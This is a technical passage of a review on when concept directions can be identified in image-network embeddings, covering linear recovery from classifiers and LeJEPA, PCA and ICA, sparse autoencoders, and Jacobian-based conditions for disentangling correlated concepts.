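The first five rows satisfy the assumptions, but two of them show poor recovery. Reizinger and colleagues suggest that training stalls once coarse features are enough for a nearly optimal loss. In instance discrimination, larger batches counteracted the effect of tight clusters. Khemakhem and colleagues found the same problem with time segments. Tight, easily separated classes may therefore make a linear embedding less likely, even though they make high accuracy easier to reach.

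The results also held when up to 80 per cent of the labels were replaced at random. Such noise does change the best scores, although Reizinger and colleagues explain the results by saying that it should not. With 100 classes, the log odds between a class with probability 0.9 and one with probability 0.05 fall from 2.89 to 2.35 after 80 per cent noise. The noisy log odds are no longer linear in the sources, so the linear result evidently survives some violations of the assumptions.

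Next they used five collections of simple images with known factors. They trained networks to predict only the object's category, then decoded the other factors linearly from the 512-dimensional embedding. With a convolutional network, the correlation between true and predicted object size in one collection was 0.99, compared with 0.21 from raw pixels. For horizontal position in photographs of a real robot arm, it was 0.83, compared with 0.14.

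The theorem cannot explain all of these results. One of the collections, dSprites, contains only three shapes, so the labels can fix at most two dimensions. The labels carry no information about position, because position has the same distribution for every shape. Yet horizontal and vertical position could both be decoded with a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.92 from the raw pixels. Some of this accuracy must have another source, such as the way convolutional networks pass on positions. The experiment compared the trained networks only with pixels, although a comparison with untrained networks would have helped to separate the effect of training from that of the architecture.

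For real photographs, Reizinger and colleagues used ImageNet-X, in which people have marked whether an image is unusual in any of 16 respects, such as pose, colour or background. They added a further factor by dividing the object classes coarsely into two halves. They then fitted linear classifiers to the features before the last layer of two networks trained on ImageNet, a standard image collection with 1,000 classes. The classifiers decoded most factors significantly better than the 50 per cent expected by chance. Some factors, such as "darker" and "brighter", could also be decoded from an untrained network or from the pixels.

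Decoding of this kind is a much weaker result than e = Dz, because a yes-or-no label depends only on which side of a threshold a factor lies. If an embedding contained the cube of whiteness, a linear classifier could separate white birds from dark ones perfectly, even though the embedding would not be linear in whiteness. An accuracy of 60 per cent shows even less, since a direction can reach it by tracking something correlated with the factor. The marked factors are also unlikely to be the true sources, as Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge. As with any linear probe, the direction is found using the labels.

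### How many dimensions can the labels fix?

*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) drops the sphere and directly assumes that the log odds are linear in the sources. The scores that give the true class probabilities are W*z, where W* is a matrix with one row per class and one column per source. The labels depend on r independent combinations of the sources, where r is the rank of W*. As before, m is the number of coordinates in the embedding, and U is the matrix whose rows are the network's class weights w_c.

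If m is at least r, every encoder that minimises the cross-entropy has the form

h(z) = Az + ν(z), with UA = W* and Uν(z) = 0.

The matrix A has rank r. The part of the embedding that influences the classification, Az, is therefore linear in the sources. The remainder ν(z) has no effect on the predicted probabilities, so training does not constrain it, and it may be any nonlinear function of the sources. Anyone who has the network has U, and can remove ν(z) by projecting the embedding onto the row space of U. A discovery method that searches the whole embedding may return directions that the labels did not constrain.

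The number of classes limits r. Adding the same vector to every row of W* changes no probability, so we can shift the rows until they sum to zero. C rows that sum to zero span at most C − 1 dimensions, so C classes fix at most C − 1 dimensions of the embedding. For the networks discussed so far, this gives the following limits.

| Network | Classes | Coordinates | Dimensions the labels can fix |
|---|---|---|---|
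| Leemann and colleagues' bird network | 200 | 512 | at most 199 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 1,000 | 2,048 | at most 999 |
| ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet | 1,000 | 768 | at most 768 |
| Convolutional network trained on dSprites shapes | 3 | 512 | at most 2 |

More than half of the ResNet-50 embedding thus lies outside the guarantee, no matter how many photographs the network was trained on. The true number of fixed dimensions, r, may be far below the limit. If the odds of every bird species depended only on the sum of whiteness and wingspan, r would be 1, and the part of the embedding that the classifier uses would contain the sum but neither source separately. The projected embedding satisfies e = Dz with an invertible D only if the labels depend on all K sources in K independent ways. The 30 directions that Leemann and colleagues looked for would fit within 199 dimensions, but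 only if the species labels depend on 30 sources in this way.

The great advantage of this theorem over the recovery theorems for auxiliary variables is that the sources can have any distribution and need not be independent within a class. Suppose whiteness and wingspan are jointly Gaussian, with means that differ between species but the same covariance matrix in all of them. The log odds between any two species are then a linear function of the sources plus a constant, however strongly whiteness and wingspan are correlated within a species. If the covariance also differed between species, the log odds would include squares and products of the sources. The theorem can allow correlation because it does not identify which linear combination is whiteness.

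When the embedding has fewer than r coordinates, the optimal encoder is in general nonlinear. Zhou and Klindt prove this by contradiction. A linear encoder Az with too few coordinates maps some combinations of sources to zero. For images with those combinations, the network gives every class the same probability, although the true probabilities differ. If this encoder were optimal, no small change to the embeddings of these images could lower the loss, which is possible only if all classes have the same weights. But such a classifier ignores the image, so even a slightly informative linear encoder does better. The proof excludes coincidences, such as two classes with identical rows in W*.

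They tested the threshold in a simulation with 64 classes and r = 8. With two, four or six coordinates, a nonlinear encoder matched the true probabilities better than the best linear one they trained, for all three source distributions they tried. With eight or ten coordinates, both matched them almost perfectly. A ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes cannot fall below the threshold, because it has 2,048 coordinates and r is at most 999. ViT-B/16, with 768 coordinates, would fall below it if the ImageNet labels depended on more than 768 combinations of sources.

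### From linear mixtures to single sources

Zhou and Klindt give two sets of extra conditions under which training yields more than a linear mixture of the sources. Under one set, each coordinate of the embedding, or neuron, represents a single source. The sources must be nonnegative and, within each class, independent and exponentially distributed, with means that depend on the class. The product of these means must be the same for all classes, and the classes must be equally common. The embedding must have as many coordinates as there are sources, its coordinates must be nonnegative, and the labels must depend on all the sources. Training must also pick the encoder with the smallest average squared activity among all optimal encoders with a given variance within classes.

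Because neither sources nor coordinates can be negative, A has no negative entries. Suppose one coordinate, or neuron, is az₁ + bz₂. Its average square contains the term 2ab times the average of z₁z₂, which is positive unless a or b is zero. Mixing two sources in one neuron therefore adds activity, and the encoder with the least activity gives each source its own neuron.

In simulations with five sources and 100 classes, the mean correlation coefficient reached 0.994 when training included weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, only three of ten runs got above 0.90 within a million steps. The coefficient fell most when sources could be negative. It dropped to 0.77 when each source had its sign flipped with probability 0.1, and to 0.05 when the probability was 0.5. The theorem also cannot apply to the full embedding of a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes, because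 it requires r to equal the number of coordinates, which is 2,048, and 1,000 classes allow an r of at most 999.

The other set of conditions concerns sparse sources, where at most k are non-zero in any image. The labels may then depend on fewer combinations of the sources than there are sources, provided that any two such images with different source values differ in at least one combination. For example, suppose exactly one of three sources is non-zero in each image, and the classifier uses only z₁ + z₃ and z₂ + z₃. The values (2, 2) could come from z₁ = z₂ = 2 and z₃ = 0, but the only solution with one non-zero source is z₃ = 2. Zhou and Klindt prove that the trained encoder has this property when the labels do, so one can recover all the sources from fewer coordinates than there are sources. They offer this as a reason why sparse autoencoders work.

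The recovery is unique only if A is known. In a simulation with 16 sources and eight coordinates, Zhou and Klindt recovered the sources almost perfectly when they used A. When they learned the dictionary from the embeddings alone, as a sparse autoencoder does, the mean correlation coefficient was about 0.86 with one active source per image and fell markedly with two or three. The sparsity assumption also does not suit traits such as wingspan, which every bird has.

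Zhou and Klindt compared four vision models, VGG-19, ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and DINOv2, on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. For each neuron, they computed an automatic score for how selectively it responds and its highest correlation with any neuron in another model. In all twelve comparisons, more selective neurons tended to have closer counterparts. We would expect this pattern if different networks found the same sources, but also if they shared the same wrong features. The comparisons also don't test whether the embeddings are linear in any underlying variables.

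### Encoders trained without labels

Many current encoders learn from pairs of related images and never see a class label. LeJEPA, which Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025, trains an encoder to give the two images in a pair similar embeddings. It also pushes the embeddings of all images towards a standard Gaussian distribution, since otherwise the encoder could give every image the same embedding. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that this recovers the sources up to a rotation or reflection if the sources are independent standard Gaussians and change between the two images according to

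z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η.

Here η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between each source's values in the two images. The embedding must have as many coordinates as there are sources.

The proof splits each coordinate of the embedding into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. Between the two images, the part of degree d has a correlation of ρ^d. With ρ = 0.9, a linear feature correlates at 0.9 and a purely quadratic one at only 0.81, so any curvature makes the paired embeddings less similar. The best encoder is therefore h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection. The Gaussian target alone would not guarantee a linear encoder, because rotating each point by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin is a nonlinear map that keeps the distribution Gaussian. However, this map moves the paired embeddings further apart.

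Klindt and colleagues also bound the error when training is imperfect. If ρ = 0.9, the loss is 0.018 above its minimum, and the coordinates of the embedding are exactly uncorrelated with unit variance, then the squared distance between h(z) and the nearest Qz averages at most 0.11. In simulations with up to 2,048 sources, a linear map from the embedding explained more than 99.9 per cent of the variance in the sources. With 4,096 sources, it explained only 66 per cent until they increased the number of samples per training step from 256 to 1,024.

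Klindt and colleagues proved that, among sources that change independently, keep the same distribution and receive additive noise, only Gaussian ones guarantee a linear optimum. They illustrated this with images of a two-jointed robot arm. When they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian distribution and set ρ to 0.99, a linear relation between the embedding and the angles explained 95 per cent of the variance. When the pairs came from an arm carrying out a task, the angles never explained more than half of the variance in the embedding. Those movements violated several assumptions, including the requirement that ρ be the same for every source.

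Augmented photographs would probably violate that last requirement too, because cropping or recolouring changes some sources much more than others. Suppose the correlation between the two versions is 0.99 for whiteness and 0.9 for wingspan. The correlation for the square of whiteness is then about 0.98, so an encoder that only had to keep its coordinates uncorrelated would do better with whiteness and its square than with whiteness and wingspan.

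Some factors cannot be Gaussian. For example, the direction from which a camera sees a bird returns to its starting point after a full turn, so no straight scale can represent it. Forcing such a factor into a Gaussian embedding can distort it, and *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) shows that the Gaussian is not special in every geometry.

An analyst also rarely knows how many sources there are. Klindt and colleagues simulated two true sources and an eight-dimensional embedding. A linear function of the embedding explained 98 per cent of the variance in the sources, but a linear function of the sources explained only 61 per cent of the variance in the embedding, because the extra coordinates contained nonlinear functions of the same two sources. A linear probe would therefore have scored almost perfectly even though many directions in the embedding were not weighted sums of the sources.

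They repeated the test on ImageNet photographs, using the ImageNet-X factors. Across the nine factors with enough examples, linear classifiers averaged 67.7 per cent accuracy with LeJEPA, 58.9 and 62.8 per cent with two other methods trained on the same images, 54.5 per cent with an untrained network and 53.3 per cent with pixels. LeJEPA's accuracy varied widely between factors, reaching 86.5 per cent for a coarse division of the object classes but only 61.6 per cent for colour and 60.5 per cent for pose. The ranking is compatible with the theory, but these scores have the same limits as those of Reizinger and colleagues.

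Even when every assumption holds, the matrix Q remains unknown. *DSReg* (2026) restates the theorem and treats this leftover rotation as the obstacle to recovering individual sources. Linear ICA cannot remove it, because the sources in the theorem are Gaussian.

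## If the mixing is linear, what singles out the individual concepts?

If training has made the embedding a linear function of the sources, e = Dz, only the matrix D remains unknown. Leemann and colleagues applied two classical results to this case, one from principal component analysis (PCA) and one from linear ICA. PCA looks for a matrix M that makes the concept scores Me uncorrelated, while ICA looks for one that makes them independent. Because lack of correlation is a weaker condition than independence, PCA needs a much stronger assumption about D.

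### Uncorrelated scores and independent scores

The PCA theorem assumes that the sources are uncorrelated, that no two have the same variance, and that D is orthogonal, meaning the encoder stores the sources along perpendicular directions. If M is also orthogonal and the scores Me are uncorrelated, then Me = PSz, where S has only 1 and −1 on its diagonal.

The proof uses the fact that MD, the product of two orthogonal matrices, can only rotate or reflect the sources. Suppose whiteness has variance 4 and wingspan variance 1. A rotation by 45 degrees gives the scores (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₂ − z₁)/√2, whose covariance is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5. PCA cannot produce these scores because its scores are uncorrelated. The covariance stays at zero only if MD just reorders the sources or flips their signs. If the variances were equal, it would stay at zero under every rotation.

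Leemann and colleagues think a real encoder is unlikely to store its sources at right angles. In the encoder e₁ = 2z₁ + z₂, e₂ = z₁ + z₂, the sources are not at right angles. With the same variances, PCA's first component for this encoder is 2.24z₁ + 1.35z₂, a mixture of whiteness and wingspan.

The ICA theorem holds for any invertible D, provided that the sources are independent and at most one is Gaussian. Under these conditions, if the scores Me are independent, then Me = PSz. If whiteness and wingspan meet the conditions, ICA can recover both from the encoder above.

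In practice, ICA usually begins by whitening the embedding, which transforms it so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The whitened embedding is a rotation of the standardised sources, whatever D was. ICA then searches for the rotation that makes the scores least Gaussian. One measure of how far a score is from Gaussian is its excess kurtosis, which for a score with mean 0 and variance 1 is the average of its fourth power, minus 3. The table shows the excess kurtosis of a score that is rotated away from a true source by some angle, when both sources have the same distribution.

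| Distribution of both sources | 0° | 22.5° | 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | −1.2 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Laplace (sharply peaked) | 3 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Gaussian | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The value is furthest from zero at the correct angle for uniform and Laplace sources. For Gaussian sources, it and every other measure of non-Gaussianity are zero at every angle.

This matters for encoders trained like LeJEPA. Even in the ideal case, a rotation remains that ICA cannot undo, and PCA cannot undo it either because all the sources have variance 1. The Gaussian shape of the embeddings is deliberate. Balestriero and LeCun prove in *LeJEPA* (2025) that a Gaussian with equal variance in all directions is the best distribution when the prediction task is not yet known. The design that helps prediction therefore removes the information that ICA needs to find the concepts. *DSReg* concludes that finding them requires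 a signal that changes under rotation, which the distribution of the embeddings cannot provide.

### Why correlated sources mislead ICA

Both methods require uncorrelated scores, so they cannot return the true sources if these are correlated. Their output then depends on how the correlation arises.

Let s and t be independent and non-Gaussian with equal variances, and suppose that whiteness is z₁ = s and wingspan is z₂ = s + t. Whiteness and wingspan then have a correlation of 0.71. The embedding is a linear mixture of s and t, so the ICA theorem applies to them, and ICA returns s and t. The first is whiteness, but the second is wingspan minus whiteness (z₂ − z₁), on which a large white bird can get the same score as a small dark one.

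Now suppose that whiteness is a + b and wingspan is a + c, where a is the effect of age on both traits and b and c each affect only one trait. If a, b and c are independent and non-Gaussian, no two weighted sums of whiteness and wingspan are independent. ICA then has no correct answer, and its uniqueness theorem, as Nelson and colleagues note, is vacuous. If a, b and c also have the same distribution, the kurtosis after whitening is the same in every direction, so a search based on kurtosis cannot single out an answer.

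### Layers before the last one

The linear results for classifiers apply to the layer just before the final one. Nelson and colleagues extend the analysis to earlier layers and to autoencoders. Their theorem is about whether trained networks agree with each other, which is a question of statistical identifiability.

Let v be the part of the network after the layer of interest. The theorem assumes that v is smooth and one-to-one and roughly preserves distances, in the sense that

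‖e − e′‖/(1 + L) ≤ ‖v(e) − v(e′)‖ ≤ (1 + L)‖e − e′‖

for embeddings e and e′ that are close together. Such a function is called bi-Lipschitz, and L measures how much it distorts distances. Suppose two networks trained from different starting points compute the same outputs. One can then translate the embeddings of the first into those of the second by running v forwards in the first network and backwards in the second. This translation changes distances by a factor of at most (1 + L)². If L is zero it preserves them exactly, and only rotations, reflections and shifts do that. If L is small, the translation is close to one of these, with an error of at most

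c √(2L + L²) Δ,

where Δ is the largest distance between any two embeddings and c depends only on the number of coordinates.

The constant c is large, about 18.8 for three coordinates, so a distortion of one per cent gives an error bound of 2.7Δ. This is larger than the whole set of embeddings, so it guarantees nothing. Reducing the bound to a tenth of Δ would require L to be about 0.000014. The condition that v be one-to-one is also hard to meet in a classifier. In the bird network, 512 coordinates feed 200 class scores, so some changes to the embedding may not affect the output.

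The bound covers the worst case, and real networks may do much better. Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of small autoencoders on handwritten digits and controlled the distortion by changing the shape of the activation function. As the distortion shrank, each pair's embeddings matched more closely up to a rotation, even though the autoencoders reconstructed the digits less accurately.

If two embeddings differ only by a rotation, ICA can remove the difference. The directions in which the data look least Gaussian rotate with the data, so ICA finds the same axes in both. A second theorem shows that small mismatches between the embeddings lead to small mismatches between the ICA scores. The theorem requires ICA to have one clearly best solution, up to the order and signs of the scores, but the sources need not be independent. In the example with s and s + t, every network would therefore yield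 the same wrong concept. In a test with two ResNet-18 classifiers, ICA removed 40 per cent of the mismatch that the best rotation could remove.

To reach the true sources, Nelson and colleagues add three assumptions:

- the sources are independent and non-Gaussian,
- the model rebuilds every image perfectly, and
- the image generator g itself nearly preserves distances.

The second excludes classifiers. To motivate the third, they consider a white square on a black background. Moving it slightly sideways changes the pixels along its two vertical edges. The number of these pixels is the same wherever the square is, so equal steps in position change the image equally. But a larger square has longer edges, so the same step changes more pixels. If the squares vary in size by a factor of two, the generator's distortion factor is 1.41, far too large for the error bound to be useful. Bird photographs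 have the same problem. If one bird covers four times as many pixels as another, the same change in plumage changes the image twice as much.

### What ICA achieves on trained autoencoders

Nelson and colleagues then applied ICA to ordinary autoencoders trained on four collections of images with known factors. They scored the results by modularity, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when each coordinate encodes only one factor. The comparison methods include three autoencoders designed for disentanglement and QLAE, an autoencoder with discrete codes.

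| Images | Plain autoencoder | With ICA | Best of the three designed for disentanglement | QLAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, simple rendered scenes | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Falcor3D, a rendered living room | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Isaac3D, a rendered kitchen | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| MPI3D, photographs of a robot arm | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.61 |

ICA greatly improved scores on the rendered collections, with almost no downside. It added practically nothing on MPI3D, the only collection of real photographs. QLAE scored higher on all four collections, although Nelson and colleagues call their results state of the art. They also followed an earlier study's protocol and used the true factors to choose the training settings, which is impossible without labels, so the scores represent the best case.

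A second application had no known factors. Biologists disable a gene in cultured cells, stain the cells and photograph them, but the pictures also vary with the plate on which the cells grew. Nelson and colleagues took embeddings from OpenPhenom, a large network trained to fill in hidden parts of such pictures. They trained a classifier to distinguish cells with a disabled gene from untreated ones, then tested it on plates it had not seen. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random treated sample above a random untreated one. Averaged over the six genes tested, it was

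- 0.69 with the original embedding,
- 0.72 after whitening,
- 0.73 after whitening and ICA, and
- 0.70 after whitening and a random rotation.

The classifier consists of decision trees, which examine one coordinate at a time, so the choice of axes affects it even though a rotation preserves all the information. ICA beat both whitening alone and the random rotation for every gene, which suggests that its axes separate the biology from the plates better than arbitrary ones do. However, whitening accounted for more of the gain than ICA did, and the test doesn't show that any single axis corresponds to one biological factor.

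### When concepts outnumber coordinates

PCA and ICA return at most as many concepts as the embedding has coordinates. A network may represent many more, for instance 4,096 concepts in 768 coordinates. We can still write e = Dz, but D now has more columns than rows. Infinitely many values of z give the same embedding, so no matrix M can undo the mixing.

Dictionary learning assumes sparsity instead of independence, meaning that only a few concepts are active in any one image. Each column of the dictionary D is the direction in which the embedding moves as a concept grows stronger. This direction can differ from the one used to read the concept from the embedding.

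Sparsity can identify a dictionary. Suppose a three-dimensional embedding space has four concept directions, and two concepts are active in each image. All images with concepts 1 and 2 lie in one plane through the origin, and those with concepts 1 and 3 lie in another. The two planes meet in a line, which gives the direction of concept 1. This argument doesn't assume independence, so the strengths of concepts 1 and 2 may be correlated, as long as the images spread out over the plane. But if concepts 1 and 2 always appear together, we see only the plane they span, and any two directions in it would describe the images equally well.

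Sparsity can also help when there are no surplus concepts. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) looks for concepts in image embeddings with a Varimax rotation, which maximises the variance of the squared scores, pushing scores towards either zero or high values. For standardised scores, this is equivalent to maximising kurtosis, as some forms of ICA do. A source that is zero in 90 per cent of images and Gaussian in the rest has an excess kurtosis of 27, so ICA can easily detect sparse sources if they are independent.

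### Four conditions for a stable dictionary

For each embedding, a sparse autoencoder produces a code that states which dictionary entries are active and how strongly. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, ask when two training runs must produce the same dictionary and the same codes. Their conditions correspond to the steps of the argument with planes:

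- The autoencoder must rebuild the embeddings accurately, so that they lie close to the planes.
- The data must be dense enough to fill each plane.
- Concepts that occur together must have sufficiently distinct directions.
- Concepts must occur in varied combinations. For every concept, some pair of images must have that concept and no other in common.

They express the third condition as

(1 − δ)‖c‖² ≤ ‖Dc‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖c‖²,

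where c is a code and δ is less than 1. For two entries of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees, δ is 0.5, and it approaches 1 as they become parallel. The classical theory requires this for every possible combination of active entries. With 4,096 entries and 40 active at a time, there are about 10⁹⁶ combinations. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello require it only for the entries active in either of two images that actually occur, which one can estimate from a sample.

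Without this condition, even a stable dictionary does not determine the codes. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The embedding (1, 1) is the sum of the first two and also about 0.75 times the sum of the other two. Two encoders could therefore assign entirely different concepts to the same image and reconstruct its embedding equally well.

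When all the conditions hold, the dictionaries and codes of two runs agree up to order and sign, and any remaining difference shrinks to zero as the rebuilding error does. While formalising the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, the researchers found that their original density condition was too weak and corrected it. The theorem does not assume that a true dictionary exists. But if one exists with the same number of entries and active concepts, it could replace the second run, and the theorem would then guarantee recovery of the true concepts.

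The fourth condition is hard for photographs to meet. If wingspan is one of the concepts, no two bird pictures share only whiteness, or only any other concept, because they also share having a wingspan. A single trait that is always present therefore makes the theorem inapplicable to all the concepts.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello tested three changes to the standard design. They allowed negative entries in the codes, added a penalty that enforces the third condition, and replaced the simple encoder with one that refines the code in five steps. The table shows how closely two runs agreed on which concepts were active, measured as the number active in both codes divided by the number active in at least one. The artificial data had 4,096 true directions, either random or clustered. The real data were DINOv2 embeddings of image patches.

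| Sparse autoencoder | Random directions | Clustered directions | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11% | 15% | 52% |
| With negative entries | 49% | 39% | 52% |
| With the penalty as well | 49% | 50% | 59% |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 99.7% | 87% | 36% |

The artificial codes contained negative values that the standard design cannot represent, which probably explains much of its poor result on them. The five-step encoder almost solved the artificial problem, but on DINOv2 it made agreement worse even though it rebuilt the embeddings more accurately than any other version. A low rebuilding error is therefore poor evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found the right concepts. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello attribute the remaining instability mainly to optimisation.

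### Concepts that occur together

Sparse methods can cope with some correlation. In a toy experiment in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), an autoencoder learned all 50 correlated features correctly when the permitted number of active features matched the true number. It learned mixtures of features when the permitted number was too low or too high, and nobody knows the true number for a real network.

Stronger co-occurrence can make training fail. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) derives a limit for its own training algorithm, which recovers all n features only if a measure of their co-occurrence stays below 1/√n, or about 0.06 for 256 features. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, studied nested features, where one tends to appear only when another does. None of 200 training runs recovered the full dictionary, although the autoencoders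 rebuilt the data almost perfectly. The learned directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.7 with the true ones, below the 0.95 that Plascencia required. Features are unlikely to be easier to recover from real activations. In language models, *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports correlations strong enough to violate the standard assumptions of sparse recovery.

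ICA is more directly vulnerable to correlated factors, because its theorem assumes that the factors are independent. Leemann and colleagues measured the effect of correlation on a classifier trained on Shapes3D, whose images vary in six factors. They gave the network a six-dimensional embedding and correlated only two of the factors, the colours of the floor and the background. The table reports DCI scores. The spread is the standard deviation of the difference between the two colours, each on a scale from 0 to 1, so a smaller spread means a stronger correlation.

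| Spread | ICA | PCA |
|---|---|---|
| No correlation | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.24 |

When the factors were independent, ICA did far better than PCA, partly because training had gathered the embeddings into distinctly non-Gaussian clusters. Correlating a single pair of factors halved ICA's score. The score partly recovered at the strongest correlation, probably because the two colours then behave almost like one factor, which leaves the remaining factors close to independent. Natural photographs contain many correlated pairs, such as the darkness and jack-o'-lanterns that misled the classifier in Leemann and colleagues' opening example. For these cases, Leemann and colleagues drop all assumptions about how the sources are distributed and use the encoder's Jacobian, which shows which pixels affect the embedding along each direction.

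## Can the way images are formed separate correlated concepts?

In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, beards and neckties appear almost exclusively on men. Rane and colleagues describe an experiment in which the concept activation vectors for the two pointed in nearly the same direction, so steering an image generator towards "necktie" also added facial hair. They conclude that the embeddings alone are not enough to distinguish the two concepts. But a beard and a necktie occupy different pixels, and anyone who has the encoder can compute which pixels affect the embedding along a given direction. Leemann and colleagues base two methods on this information.

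### Two assumptions about the image generator

The Jacobian of the image generator, J_g(z), has one row per pixel and one column per source. Each column lists how much every pixel changes when one source increases slightly and the others stay fixed. For an image with four pixels and two sources, the columns might be

w₁ = (1, 2, 0, 0) and w₂ = (0, 0, 1, 3).

The first source affects only pixels 1 and 2, and the second only pixels 3 and 4.

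A generator has disjoint mechanisms if no pixel in any image responds to more than one source. Formally, |J_g(z)|ᵀ|J_g(z)| must be a diagonal matrix for every z, where the bars denote the absolute value of each entry. The pixels a source affects may differ between images, so a bird's legs can appear anywhere in the photograph. Leemann and colleagues argue that images are often composed this way, with separate sources controlling a bird's wings, legs and head.

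A generator has independent mechanisms if the columns of its Jacobian are orthogonal:

J_g(z)ᵀJ_g(z) = S(z),

where S(z) is a diagonal matrix that may differ between images. Its entries are the squared lengths of the columns. Disjoint columns are always orthogonal, but orthogonal columns may share pixels. Moving a white bird slightly to the right against a dark background brightens the pixels along its right edge and darkens those along its left edge. Making its plumage whiter brightens the pixels along both edges. The products of the two effects are positive on the right and negative on the left, so they cancel.

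This second condition comes from Gresele and colleagues, who motivate it with the cocktail party problem. A speaker's position determines how the voice reaches each microphone, and nobody coordinates the speakers' positions. They express this absence of fine-tuning as orthogonality. "Independent" therefore describes how the sources affect the observations, not how they are distributed. Gresele and colleagues also assume that the sources are statistically independent, but Leemann and colleagues drop that assumption.

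Whiteness and wingspan do not quite meet either condition. On a dark background, a longer wing and whiter plumage both brighten the pixels at the wing tips, so the products of their effects cannot sum to zero. But the violation may be small. If the plumage covers 10,000 pixels, a longer wing changes 100 of them, and each source changes all its pixels equally, the cosine of the angle between the two columns is 0.1, compared with 0 for orthogonal columns. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that most real images satisfy the conditions only approximately.

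### The faithful encoder

Nobody can compute J_g for real photographs, because the generator is unknown. What one can compute is the encoder's Jacobian, J_f(x), which has one row per coordinate of the embedding and one column per pixel. Each row is the gradient of a coordinate, which lists how strongly the coordinate responds to each pixel. To connect the two Jacobians, Leemann and colleagues assume that the encoder is faithful, which means two things:

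- The embedding is linear in the sources, f(g(z)) = Dz, with an invertible matrix D.
- The encoder is "lazy". If a small change v to the pixels is perpendicular to every column of J_g(z), so that no combination of sources could cause any part of it, then the embedding does not respond, and J_f(g(z))v = 0.

The first condition alone would not be enough. Suppose the four-pixel images are x = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ and an encoder computes e₁ = x₁ + x₃ and e₂ = x₂ + x₄. Its embedding is (z₁ + z₂, 2z₁ + 3z₂), which is linear in the sources and loses no information. The gradients of the two coordinates, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1), share no pixels. A search for non-overlapping gradients would therefore accept both axes as concepts, although each mixes the two sources.

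This encoder is not lazy, because it responds to a change that neither source can cause. Raising pixel 1 by 2 and lowering pixel 2 by 1 raises e₁ by 2 and lowers e₂ by 1. Such changes never occur in the images, so the embeddings do not reveal the problem.

Leemann and colleagues support laziness by observing that a network's gradients tend to highlight the relevant parts of an image, if noisily. Direct measurements are less encouraging. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) generated images of handwritten digits from 10 latent factors, so they knew which changes to the 1,024 pixels the factors could cause. They then trained a classifier and measured what fraction of its gradient's length lay within those changes. A random gradient would score about 0.1. The standard classifier scored 0.31, and one trained to resist deliberately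 misleading alterations scored 0.68.

These are gradients of class scores, but a class score is a weighted sum of the last layer's coordinates, so the fraction would have been 1 if that layer had been lazy. Bordt and colleagues also found that the fraction rose early in training and then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. They prove that a classifier can make no errors and still, for almost half of the images, have gradients perpendicular to every possible change.

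Two papers give theoretical reasons to expect this. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that when all the training data lie in a linear subspace, a small network can keep a large gradient perpendicular to that subspace. According to *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026), each training objective constrains only part of the encoder's Jacobian. For example, an objective that compares augmented versions of an image constrains only how the encoder responds to the pixel changes that the augmentations produce. Laziness is therefore a substantial assumption, and neither accurate classification nor a linear embedding implies it.

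### From the generator's Jacobian to the encoder's

If the encoder is faithful, its gradients reveal the columns of J_g. Leemann and colleagues call this result the transfer lemma. It concerns an encoder that has already separated the sources, so that each coordinate is a multiple of one source. The lemma states that

J_f(g(z)) = P′S′J_g(z)ᵀ,

where P′ reorders the rows and S′ rescales them. In other words, the pixels to which a coordinate responds are the pixels that its source changes, in the same proportions.

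Let v be the gradient of a coordinate that equals z₁. The other sources do not affect this coordinate, so v is perpendicular to w₂, …, w_K. Write v as a multiple of w₁ plus a remainder b perpendicular to w₁. If the columns of J_g are orthogonal, b is perpendicular to all of them, so no source can cause the change b, and a lazy encoder does not respond to it. The coordinate's response to b is v·b = ‖b‖², so b must be zero. Raising z₁ by one unit must raise the coordinate by one unit, so v = w₁/‖w₁‖².

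The lemma's proof requires orthogonal columns, but its statement omits this assumption. For example, if w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (1, 1), a coordinate equal to z₁ has gradient (1, −1), which is not a multiple of w₁. Both criteria guarantee orthogonality, so the theorems that use the lemma are unaffected.

A faithful encoder generally mixes the sources. Applying the lemma to D⁻¹f, which separates them, and then multiplying by D gives

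J_f(g(z)) = D S(z)⁻¹ J_g(z)ᵀ.

The encoder's gradients are thus weighted sums of the sources' pixel patterns, with weights from the same matrix D that mixes the sources in the embedding. Concept discovery methods can therefore look for D in the gradients instead of in the distribution of the embeddings.

### Disjoint mechanisms

Suppose the generator has disjoint mechanisms and the encoder is faithful. The first theorem of Leemann and colleagues states that if an invertible matrix M makes the rows of MJ_f disjoint in even a single image, then

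Me = PSz for every z.

This is recovery up to permutation and scale.

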